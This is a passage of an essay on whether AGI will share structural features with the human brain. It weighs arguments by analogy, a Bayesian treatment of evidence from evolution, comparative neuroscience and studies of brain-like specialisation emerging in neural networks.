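In these cases, evolved and engineered designs agree most often on general principles that physics or the task imposes, such as getting lift from a moving wing or forming an image with a lens. They agree less often on parts and layout, such as how a flier produces thrust, which way a retina faces and what shape a gear tooth has. This is partly because almost any two solutions match if they are described generally enough. A wheel and a foot, for example, both push backwards against the ground. "AGI will have some kind of memory" is therefore a much safer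 prediction than "AGI will have a counterpart to the hippocampus", but it is also much less useful to anyone trying to build AGI.

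## How much can one evolved example tell us?

Someone who predicts that AGI will have a counterpart to the hippocampus because AGI and the brain are alike in some respects is reasoning by analogy. The objection from wheels is usually an analogy too. Evolution and engineers arrived at different designs for transport, so they may arrive at different designs for intelligence. Anyone who rejects the hippocampus argument just for being an analogy would have to reject this one as well.

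### Likenesses, differences and reasons

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), laid out an analogy as a table. One column is for the source, which people already know about, and the other is for the target, which they want to know about. The rows list known likenesses, known differences and open points. John Maynard Keynes had called these the positive, negative and neutral analogy in 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). With F again standing for any feature of the brain, an argument from the brain might look like this:

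| | Brain | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Known likenesses | Copes with a very wide range of tasks, learns from experience | The same |
| Known differences | Grows from an embryo, consists of cells, owes its form to selection for reproduction | People assemble it, it runs on chips, it serves purposes people choose |
| Open point | Has F | May have F |

Counting similarities and differences doesn't show how strong an analogy is. John Stuart Mill suggested that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the chance that they agree in another is 0.9. But nobody knows how to count properties. "Consists of cells" could be one difference or a thousand, and people arguing a case choose the similarities and differences that support it. A similarity can even weaken the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5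 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was probably a better place for life.

Hesse therefore required a causal link between the known likenesses and the inferred feature, which may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and the electricity people made in laboratories, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the sulphurous smell. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he suggested that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with this one, only that they went together. His conclusion was also modest: "Let the experiment be made." An argument from the brain is similarly safe when it only recommends an experiment, such as building an AI system with separate modules to see whether it works better.

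The brain is a poor basis for predicting which features AGI will have because it is a single case. The billions of human brains all share one inherited design. A single case is sometimes enough. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect the next to melt at the same temperature, because chemists know which conditions matter. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright defends generalising from one experiment when the experimenter controls the materials and has secure background knowledge. The brain's evolution was not a controlled experiment, and we don't know which conditions produced most of its features.

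Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) sets two requirements for an argument by analogy. The arguer must state how the known similarities are connected to the inferred feature in the source, and give some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. In one of Bartha's examples, the fact that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but the argument depends on whether the proof for rectangles carries over to boxes.

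One proof uses the fact that positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The two sides of a rectangle have a fixed sum, and their product is the area. The proof also works for a box with sides a, b and c, because the face areas ab, bc and ca have a fixed sum and their product is (abc)², the square of the volume.

Arguments from the brain often don't explain why a feature that helps the brain would also help a machine. Modular wiring is an example. If modules help the brain only because they save wiring, they may not help a machine. If they help because they stop the learning of one skill from disturbing another, the benefit is more likely to carry over, because it concerns learning itself. The argument from learning is much stronger than the argument from wiring, even though the similarities and differences between brain and machine are the same in both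 cases.

Bartha's requirements apply to the comparison with wheels only when someone uses it as an analogy. Wheels don't have to resemble brains to be a counterexample to the rule that engineers always end up with evolution's designs. But someone who uses wheels to predict that AGI will be unlike the brain is drawing an analogy, and would have to say why animals lack wheels and then show that the same reason applies to some design for intelligence. Twisted blood vessels and soft ground, two proposed reasons, have no obvious counterpart in thinking. The prediction is therefore speculative until somebody names a design for intelligence that evolution couldn't reach or had no use for.

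### Hume on inferring causes from products

The design argument is an inference from the order in the world to a divine maker. It moves from similar products to similar causes, while the wheel objection moves from different causes to different products. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Cleanthes compares the world to a great machine made up of smaller machines. Because human minds make machines, he concludes that something like a human mind made the world.

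Another character, Philo, answers that an analogy weakens with every departure from the cases people have observed. Someone who has seen blood circulate in many people can be sure that it circulates in the next person. Seeing it circulate in frogs and fishes gives only a strong presumption about people. Some investigators inferred that sap circulates in plants too, but more careful experiments proved them wrong. We can infer a builder from a house because we have seen many houses and their builders, but nobody has watched worlds being made.

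Philo adds that minds aren't the only source of order. Trees and animals produce ordered offspring without knowing how. If spiders were a planet's only inhabitants, they would find it natural to think that the world had been spun from a belly. The theory of natural selection later gave this point a much firmer basis by explaining how an eye can suit its purpose, as a camera does, without having been designed by a mind.

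This weakens Cleanthes's argument, but it also limits the wheel objection. If similar products can have different causes, then different causes don't guarantee different products. If we know only that evolution made the brain and that engineers will make AGI, we can't say whether the two will share F. Philo warns against accepting a system because of a slight analogy or rejecting one "on account of a small incongruity", and his warning applies to both sides.

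### How much evidence does the objection remove?

Probability theory can make the disagreement more precise. Let H be the claim that general intelligence requires F. If H is true, the brain was bound to have F, and AGI will have it too. If H is false, evolution may still produce F, with probability q, and engineers may still build AGI with F, with probability e. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of H after someone finds F in the brain is

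P(H | brain has F) = P(H) / [P(H) + (1 − P(H)) × q].

Suppose that H has a prior probability of 0.3 and that e is also 0.3. Before anyone looks at the brain, the chance that AGI has F is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Finding F in the brain changes it as follows:

| Chance that evolution yields F even if H is false (q) | Probability of H afterwards | Chance that AGI has F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
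| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured q or e for any feature of the brain. The prior is also hard to choose. It should be what someone would believe without knowing about the brain, but people get most of their ideas about intelligence from observing humans. Anyone whose prior already reflects the brain would count that evidence twice.

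The wheel objection is, in effect, a claim that q is high. Finding F in the brain multiplies the odds on H by 1/q, which is 5 when q is 0.2 but only 1.25 when q is 0.8. Evolution would have given horses legs whether or not a wheeled vehicle could carry the same load, so the legs were almost no evidence that land vehicles need them. But q can't be greater than 1, so a high q can reduce the evidence for H to nothing but can't turn it into evidence against H. The inequality in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* amounts to the claim that q is below 1 for an ensemble brain, and the strength of the evidence depends on how far below.

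Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, gives a clear example of an argument that q is high, although it concerns the speed of AI progress and not the structure of AGI. Some people argue that because the least and most intelligent humans have almost identical brains, the range of human intelligence must be narrow, and AI will pass through it very quickly. Grace asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely crawl because they are broken. Fixing one might take an afternoon, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into it, while a home-made car that crawls at the same speed might need two centuries of work to become as fast.

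Harmful mutations keep appearing in people and selection keeps removing them. This alone could produce a wide range of ability around a single design. The range would exist however hard it was to design a better mind, so it is weak evidence that designing one is easy. Grace concedes that other explanations are possible, but one reasonably likely explanation is enough to limit the inference. If there is an even chance that evolution would have produced F for unrelated reasons, q is at least 0.5. With the numbers in the table, finding F in the brain could then raise the chance that AGI has it to at most 0.62.

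So far e has stayed fixed. But if evolution and AI training share biases, such as a preference for designs they can reach by small improvements, finding F in the brain also makes it more likely that training will produce F, even when intelligence doesn't require it. With q at 0.2, a rise in e from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the chance that AGI has F from 0.78 to 0.84. When q is high, e can rise less. With q at 0.8, e can rise only to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, even if brains have F in every case where AGI would have it, which would make the chance that AGI has F 0.59.

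Finding F in the brain would be evidence that AGI will lack F only if it lowered e enough to outweigh the support for H. That could happen if F suits cells but hinders chips. The wheel example gives no reason to think this is true of any particular feature of the brain.

### One function, many structures

Whether H is true for a particular F is close to a question that philosophers have debated since 1967. Hilary Putnam argued then that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly, so pain can't be identical with one kind of brain state. Philosophers call the idea that many structures can perform one function multiple realisation. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as economics. Coins, notes and cheques can all serve as money, and a physical description of everything that could do so would be an endless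 list, with no physical law that applies to just the things on it. If general intelligence is like money in this way, H is false for any F that names a particular structure.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that this argument depends on comparing minds more loosely than brains. People treat pain in a human and an octopus as the same state because of a rough resemblance, but treat small differences between their brains as differences in kind. Bechtel and Mundale argued that minds and brains match up much better when both are compared at the same level of detail. They also pointed out, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, that neuroscientists have learned a great deal about human vision from monkeys. Ken Aizawa answered that researchers can usefully compare two brains without assuming that the brains work the same way.

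Lawrence Shapiro made a related point about corkscrews in 2000. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull a cork in the same way, because the metal doesn't affect how they do the job. If two devices pull corks in different ways, we can say little about both except that they pull corks. Shapiro called such generalisations "numbingly dull". The prediction that AGI will have some kind of memory is safe, but dull in the same way.

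Shapiro's dilemma leaves out a kind of case that Aizawa described in 2013, in which relevant differences cancel out. For example, doubling both the length and the cross-sectional area of a wire leaves its electrical resistance unchanged. Length and cross-sectional area both affect resistance, and physicists have useful laws about it. Carrie Figdor adds evidence from brain scans that the same task can activate different areas in different people, or in one person on different occasions.

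In *The Mind Incarnate*, Shapiro (2004) made the bolder claim that only a handful of brain designs could support a psychology like ours. *Corkscrews and kites; vats and bodies* (2007), a review, discusses this claim, known as the mental constraint thesis. Part of the evidence is that different mammals' brains arrange information from the senses as maps, so that neighbouring points on the skin or the retina send signals to neighbouring points in the brain. If Shapiro is right, any brain that thinks like a human brain must also be structured much like a human brain.

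Applying this thesis to AGI needs further argument, because machines may not share the brain's constraints. Maps keep connections short, for example, which may matter less on a chip. "Requires" can also be too strong. When researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, the ferrets could still see, though not as well as ordinary ferrets. Normal visual cortex is therefore better for vision but not strictly necessary, and engineers could make up for a worse arrangement with more computing power.

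### Birds and octopuses

In Hume's *Dialogues*, Cleanthes protests that Philo's standards would also rule out astronomy, because nobody who accepted Copernicus had seen other earths move. Philo answers that they had, since the Moon and Venus are other earths. Other intelligent animals might similarly give us more cases to reason from than the human brain alone.

Crow and parrot brains weigh 1 to 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. But *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, describes the birds' cognitive abilities as on a par with those of great apes. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 324 million years ago. Much of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, became a six-layered neocortex in mammals, while most of it consists of clusters of neurons in birds.

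For a long time, anatomists saw no layers in the bird pallium. *Conscious birds* (2025) describes researchers using polarised light to trace nerve fibres and finding layers and columns there, but only in areas that handle the senses. If the remaining areas support planning and problem-solving in crows, those abilities don't require a layered cortex. This is much stronger evidence than another species with layers would be, because one intelligent animal that lacks a feature is enough to refute the claim that its abilities require that feature.

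When birds and mammals do share a feature, it matters whether they inherited it or evolved it separately. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) investigated this by comparing when neurons formed in the embryo, and which genes were active in them, in chicks, geckos and mice. They found that circuits with similar functions formed at different times and from different parts of the embryo. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which look similar but develop very differently.

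The two cases are still only partly independent, because both brains evolved from a shared set of cell types. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also found that neurons using GABA, a chemical that quiets other neurons, develop similarly across the species, while most neurons using glutamate, which excites other neurons, have diversified. The 2026 study *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* likewise notes that many cell types remain alike in vertebrates whose forebrains have very different layouts.

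Under the formula, a second lineage with F is stronger evidence if it is independent of the first. If q is 0.8 and H is false, the chance that two fully independent lineages both have F is 0.8², or 0.64. Finding F in both raises the chance that AGI has F to 0.58, compared with 0.54 for one lineage. If shared ancestry makes F 95% likely in the second lineage once the first has it, the second lineage raises the chance that AGI has F by only about one percentage point.

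*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that evolved separately in clever birds and in mammals and may be "hard-to-replace" for complex cognition:

- many neurons in the areas that combine information
- a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply of dopamine to these areas
- neural activity that can hold information in working memory

Working memory is the best candidate for something AGI will also need, because many tasks require holding information for a while. Dopamine is a weaker candidate because birds and mammals both inherited cells that make it, so its use in both may only show that it was available.

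Inheritance is an even bigger problem for evidence from molecules. Flies, sea slugs and mice all rely on a protein called CREB to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. The philosopher John Bickle uses this to argue against multiple realisation. But he also explains that evolution rarely changes molecules that a cell's basic chemistry depends on, so related species would share CREB even if many other molecules could do its job. Finding CREB in three related species is therefore hardly better evidence about what AGI needs than finding it in one.

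Octopuses are a more independent case, because their ancestors separated from ours when nervous systems were still very simple. In 2003 Binyamin Hochner and colleagues found that stimulating the vertical lobe, a part of the octopus brain involved in learning, strengthened its connections and that they stayed stronger. Connections in the mammalian hippocampus do the same, but many of them depend on a receptor that the vertical lobe doesn't need for this. So the shared ability to strengthen connections is better evidence about learning in general than the receptor is.

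Adding more species can't remove a bias that affects all of evolution. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved powered flight separately, and all four groups evolved flapping wings. Someone who gave "flight requires flapping" a prior of 0.3, set q at 0.5 for each group and treated the four as independent would have ended up 87% sure of it. But they weren't independent, because all four had to fly with muscles, which have to lengthen again after each pull. Crows and octopuses also can't do nearly as wide a range of tasks as people can. Studying them can test claims about ingredients of intelligence, such as memory or planning, but people are still the only evolved example of intelligence with that range.

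### When does an inference from the brain survive?

An inference from the brain to AGI has a good chance of surviving the wheel objection if it passes five tests:

1. F is specific enough that a working system could lack it.
2. Someone can explain why the task calls for F without mentioning cells, embryos, skulls or reproduction.
3. F is less common in animals with little intelligence. If they have it too, evolution probably has other reasons to produce it, and q is high.
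4. Intelligent animals that evolved separately have F, preferably built from different parts, and none of them lacks it.
5. When engineers remove F from a system and leave the rest alone, the system does worse, and extra computing doesn't make up the loss.

The explanation in the second test matters most, because without it a long list of species can mislead, as it would have for flapping. The experiment in the fifth test is the only direct check on whether engineers can do without F, but if they fail, they may just not have found the right alternative yet.

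Sleep meets some of these tests but not others. It is fairly specific, and mammals, birds and octopuses all do it. One theory is that brains need sleep to settle new memories, which would suggest that any system that learns needs something similar. But Ravi Nath and colleagues reported in 2017 that jellyfish, which have no brain, also enter a sleep-like state. Evolution therefore seems to produce sleep even in animals that have very little to remember, so finding it in people is weak evidence that AGI will need it. The brain's specialised areas for recognising faces are similarly weak evidence about general intelligence, because macaques have them too.

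## Which features of the brain have appeared in AI systems?

AI systems can now do enough of what people do that we can look for the brain's features in them directly. But people still disagree about the brain's specialised modules, the feature DragonGod relied on most.

### Where do the brain's modules come from?

Many evolutionary psychologists think that natural selection built a separate circuit for each important task and that learning fills in the details. The same regions of the cortex do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and many do similar jobs in other species. Damage to one region can cause a narrow disability, such as face blindness, and the patient may never fully recover.

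Jacob Cannell thinks the brain is close to its physical limits and is also a general learning machine. On this view, people inherit a learning procedure, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and they learn everything else. Cannell cites ferrets that were rewired to see with their auditory cortex, which then developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex. Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes. They process the echoes mainly in what would normally be visual cortex, a region that evolution is unlikely to have prepared for sonar.

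A critic on LessWrong objected that rewired regions work less well than the usual ones. The critic also argued that if the cortex were a general learner, a healthy region should take over from a damaged one, and the layout shouldn't be so similar from person to person. Cannell answered that people do recover from strokes, though slowly, and that damage to a learned skill looks the same as damage to an innate one. Cannell also suggested that a region may become visual because it is closest to the input from the eyes. This explains the first visual and auditory areas well, but it explains less about areas far from any sense organ, such as those people use to think about what others believe.

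The economist Robin Hanson reached a third view by comparing brains with single-celled organisms. Many of these organisms use considerable resources to make far more enzymes than they need in any one environment, because a large stock can combine in new ways when conditions change. A brain might likewise hold a very large set of mental tools and a simple way to search for useful combinations. This would explain why the active volume of the brain shrinks as someone gets better at a task, and why losing half a brain can do less harm than one might expect. Hanson expected AI to improve gradually as people collected more tools. Cannell expected progress to come from large networks with simple learning rules, and so far developers have mostly taken that approach.

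According to all three accounts, an adult brain contains specialised parts. The dispute is about whether evolution built them in or something more general produced them. This is hard to settle by studying brains, because nobody can raise a person without the inherited layout. But researchers can train an artificial network without built-in modules and check whether it develops any.

### Faces and objects

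Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained image-recognition networks on faces, objects or both. The networks trained on only one task were poor at the other. A network trained on both developed separate systems for the two. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," said Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers. Disabling the units that mattered most for faces damaged face recognition much more than object recognition, and the reverse was true of the object units. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages of processing stayed general and the last stages became dedicated to faces, as in the brain.

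DragonGod cited face blindness as evidence that the brain is an ensemble. The damaged network also has something like face blindness, even though a single general training procedure produced the whole network. So face blindness doesn't show that evolution built a face circuit or that the brain lacks a general way of learning. It still supports part of DragonGod's view, because a general procedure can produce parts of an ensemble.

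The networks also separated other categories to varying degrees, including food, although nobody had yet firmly established that the brain has a region specialised for it. A year later, Jain, Wang and colleagues reported two such regions, one on either side of the face area, in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (2023). They analysed brain scans of eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, and confirmed the result in a second experiment with greyscale pictures of food.

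This kind of agreement between the brain and the networks is more informative than a similarity researchers already knew to look for. But *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* (2024) argues that the brain regions that respond to food do so because it is a kind of object people pick up and use, since tools produce similar responses. If so, the brain doesn't treat food as a separate category, and the agreement with the networks is less close than it first appeared.

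A follow-up study, *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025), looked at people's habit of seeing faces in things such as clouds and electrical sockets. It compared networks trained on different combinations of tasks with people's judgments and brain signals. The human-like pattern emerged in networks trained to recognise both faces and objects, which suggests that the habit is a by-product of doing both tasks together.

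Some likeness to the brain appears without training. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled the weights of AlexNet, a network whose layered design resembles the visual system, and found units that responded selectively to faces. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) reports that a network's layout alone made it somewhat similar to the brain, but that the order of its layers matched the order of the brain's visual areas only after training.

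Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested neural networks for many effects found in human vision. Untrained networks already showed some of them, such as giving more weight to a figure's overall shape than to its details. Others appeared only after training on object recognition, including the Thatcher effect, in which a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright but almost normal when it is inverted. A third group never appeared, including the way people handle three-dimensional shape and objects that partly hide each other. Since the networks recognised objects without them, these effects can't be necessary for recognising objects in photographs, although they may be necessary for moving among real objects.

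### Language and reasoning

The human brain has a language network, mostly in the left hemisphere. Neuroscientists find it by comparing its response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) gave 18 language models the same test, using 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, and marked the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences. They then disabled those units in ten of the models. Models that had completed "The quick brown fox" correctly now produced gibberish, while disabling an equal number of random units made little difference. Disabling just one unit in 800 clearly harmed the models' grammar if the researchers chose the units by this test.

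The results for other abilities were mixed. People use separate brain networks for demanding problems and for thinking about other minds. The researchers found units specialised for reasoning in only three of the ten models, and for social inference in only four.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, returned to the question with larger models and a different method. They gave six models with 24 to 123 billion weights 46 tasks, divided into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to getting the right answer and picked the 0.1% that contributed most.

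Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. The researchers then took the top neurons for one task, replaced their activity with the activity from the other problem in the pair, and measured how much accuracy fell on the remaining tasks:

| Task that supplied the neurons | Fall in accuracy on tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
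|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The neurons might merely track vocabulary, since physical problems mention objects and social ones mention feelings. GPT-2, an old model that can't solve the reasoning tasks, handles the same words but showed only the division between language and everything else. This suggests that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the other divisions, though GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in many other ways.

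"Modular" also means something weaker here than in Salatiello's proposal, where it describes how the parts of a system connect. Han and colleagues measured which neurons matter for which tasks, not how densely those neurons connect, and the neurons for different kinds of reasoning lay side by side in the same layers. Even among tasks of the same kind, most of the top neurons differed. The models divide labour in a way that resembles the brain's, but nobody has shown that they share the brain's layout.

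The choice of method also affects the answer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for neurons specific to English or Chinese in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but the corresponding result for English didn't hold up. A neuron can respond strongly to a language without affecting what the model does, so ranking neurons by activity gives a different list from ranking them by effect. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by activity, while Han and colleagues ranked them by estimated effect. This may partly explain why only the later study found clear divisions between kinds of reasoning, although its models were also larger and more capable.

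### How well do AI models predict brain activity?

Researchers also look for similarities between networks and brains by showing the same pictures or sentences to a network and to people or monkeys. They fit a linear formula that predicts each brain signal from the network's activity, then test it on new pictures or sentences. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and actual signals, adjusted for noise in the recordings.

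For several years after 2012, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. This encouraged the idea that brains and machines were converging on the best solution. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that the trend had reversed. Predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, and explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Networks with higher accuracy than that predicted the neurons less well. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that is more accurate than people, predicted them no better than a small network from 2019.

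Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object, and compared these with the parts the networks used. The most accurate networks often relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts people had marked, the networks matched the monkeys' neurons better. So these networks can work more like primate vision, but training for accuracy alone doesn't produce this result.

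Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found a plateau instead of a decline. They tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, and fitted curves of the form

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α),

where S is the score and X is the amount of training data, the computing used or the size of the network. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. As X grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S levels off at E. Adding training data helped more than enlarging the network.

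Differences between kinds of network also shrank. CORnet-S, whose design copies features of the visual system, scored well after very little training. Vision transformers, which have less of the brain's structure built in, started far behind but caught up with more data and could overtake CORnet-S. Copying the brain therefore helped early on but became unnecessary with more training. A network's score also depends on how many brain recordings are used to fit the formula, and using more of them produced the largest gains.

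*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), an earlier study of over 600 networks, reports that larger networks kept getting closer to people's behaviour in recognising objects even after the match with neurons had levelled off. A machine's behaviour can apparently become more human without its internal workings becoming more like the brain's.

The match between language models and the brain also levels off early. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested a family of models at 34 stages of training. The models read about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but their match with people's language network peaked at around 8 billion, less than 3% of the way through. The match rose along with the models' grasp of grammar, while their knowledge and reasoning kept improving long after the peak. This is expected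 if the brain's language network mostly handles language, as neuroscientists think, but it means that a good match there is little evidence about the rest of intelligence.

*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) compared language models by how accurately they predicted brain scans of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion weights predicted the scans as well as models with 14 billion, but models with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. Compressing the models often damaged their handling of grammar without reducing their accuracy in predicting the scans, so this accuracy doesn't measure everything that makes a model good at language.

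The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) lists several other studies in which larger models scored higher, including one in which the score rose with the logarithm of model size. This may be partly because a larger model gives the formula more numbers to work with. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held the count of those numbers constant in their 2025 study, size no longer reliably predicted the score.

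Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, doubts that these scores show any likeness between models and brains. A model's activity can predict a brain signal merely because both change when a new word arrives. Jia compared real model activity with meaningless substitutes, such as the same activity shifted in time, or random numbers that vary just as smoothly. The real activity beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but it did not beat the best substitute in any of those 196.

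A test this strict might reject everything, so Jia checked whether one brain recording could pass part of it when compared with another. Repeated recordings passed in one dataset, but comparisons between different people failed in a second. The test may be too demanding for some of the data, and Jia limits the conclusion to the models and recordings in the study. Still, a positive prediction score is much weaker evidence than "brain alignment" suggests.

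### What AI systems do without

Large language models differ from brains in more basic ways:

| | Human brain | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning signal | Unknown in detail; connections change with local activity and chemicals such as dopamine | Backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to the error |
| Signals between units | Mostly brief all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes | Numbers, calculated layer by layer |
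| Memory | Experience changes connections throughout life | Weights usually stay fixed during use; the model works from the text in front of it and any stored notes |
| Words encountered | Under 100 million by about age 13 | Over 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in 2024 |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts for one data-centre chip, and large models run on many |

Backpropagation calculates the slopes used in gradient descent. It passes errors backward through the network using the same weights that carried the signals forward. A typical synapse carries signals one way, and nobody has found a mechanism in the brain that does exactly the same job, though several research groups have proposed approximations. AI systems also learn from about 100,000 times as much experience as children do. This gap partly reflects what evolution built into the brain before birth, and children also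 learn from seeing, touching and moving.

AI systems have nevertheless become very capable. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures how long a task would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks, mostly in software, whose answers a computer can check. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. A machine doesn't need spikes, or a brain's way of learning, to write large programs or settle open problems in mathematics, just as a land vehicle doesn't need legs.

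AGI may still need some of these features, because the lack of one may explain something AI systems still do badly. Lasting memory is the most plausible candidate. A person who starts a job keeps learning for months, and an AI system doing the same job would also need some way to retain experience. But stored notes or occasional retraining might meet that need without anything like the brain's memory.

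The speed of progress also counts against DragonGod's prediction that an ensemble would improve slowly. The models that Han and colleagues studied contain something like an ensemble, with different neurons for different kinds of problem. Developers have improved such models in many domains at once by using more data and computing power, although they also train for particular skills such as programming. Evidently, a general training procedure can improve many specialised parts together.

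AI systems don't have the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses either. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this "strange intelligence". A system can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and can make errors within its best subjects that few people would make. They see no way to rank such a system on a single scale of intelligence, because goals and environments are endless and there is no neutral way to weight them. People's abilities are uneven too. We pick up languages easily as children, but we are poor at abstract logic and can hold very little in mind at once.

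They argue that an AI may therefore have general intelligence despite making a silly mistake, or lack it despite scoring highly on an IQ test. This makes AGI harder to recognise if it is defined by the range of human tasks, since a system might do brilliantly on most of them and fail at a scattered few. These uneven abilities are also a reason not to assume that AI systems solve problems as people do, although a machine with a brain's structure might have odd gaps too if it learned only from text.

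### Could the likeness be inherited?

Han and colleagues compare the shared division of labour to echolocation, which bats and whales evolved separately. Biologists treat such cases as a sign that the task favours the solution. Similarly, if evolution and gradient descent both produce specialised parts, specialisation may be "a general principle of how intelligent systems tend to be organized".

Part of this argument is sound. One theory is that the brain specialises because using few neurons at a time saves energy. The models specialised even though their training didn't penalise them for using more neurons, so saving energy can't be the only cause of specialisation. The researchers suggest that specialisation instead prevents interference between skills, a reason that could apply to any system that learns.

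But bats and whales evolved echolocation independently, whereas people designed artificial neural networks with brains in mind, beginning with the simplified neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Kunihiko Fukushima based the neocognitron, the 1980 forerunner of the networks that Dobs and colleagues used, on findings about the visual cortex of cats. Designers may therefore have built in some of the resemblance between such networks and visual cortex, as the results from untrained networks suggest.

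Language models have a second link to the brain, because they learn from text that people wrote. A brain with separate systems for social and physical reasoning may produce text that keeps the two apart, and a model trained to continue that text may end up with the same division. Nobody has shown that this happens. The comparison with GPT-2 rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which shared vocabulary alone produces the division, but it doesn't rule out an effect of how people pose problems and write out the solutions.

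Researchers' choice of tasks can make AI systems look more like the brain. Han and colleagues chose four kinds of task because neuroscientists had already linked each to a network in the brain. A computer program that grouped the tasks by shared artificial neurons, without being told the categories, largely recovered the four kinds. This is impressive, but tasks of other kinds might have revealed divisions with no counterpart in the brain.

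All these links weaken the evidence that intelligence requires a feature shared by brains and AI systems, just as common ancestry weakens the evidence from features shared by birds and mammals. This matters little for predicting whether next year's language models will have specialised neurons, because we can look at this year's models without knowing why they have them or whether brains do. But anyone who claims that every AGI must have specialised parts needs to rule out inheritance as the reason brains and AI systems share them.

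Differences between brains and AI systems are easier to interpret than similarities. Designers take inspiration from the brain and train systems on human text, and both tend to make AI systems resemble brains. A difference that appears anyway is therefore good evidence that the task doesn't require the brain's solution. For example, the most accurate vision networks learned from photographs that people took and labelled, but still came to rely on different parts of the picture than people do.

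### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to prevent a feature from developing and see whether the system performs worse. Researchers could train two models of the same size on the same data, but penalise one for specialisation, meaning the use of different neurons for different tasks. If that model learned more slowly or did worse, and extra computing didn't make up the difference, specialisation would have a benefit. If it did equally well, specialisation would look more like a by-product of training than a requirement.

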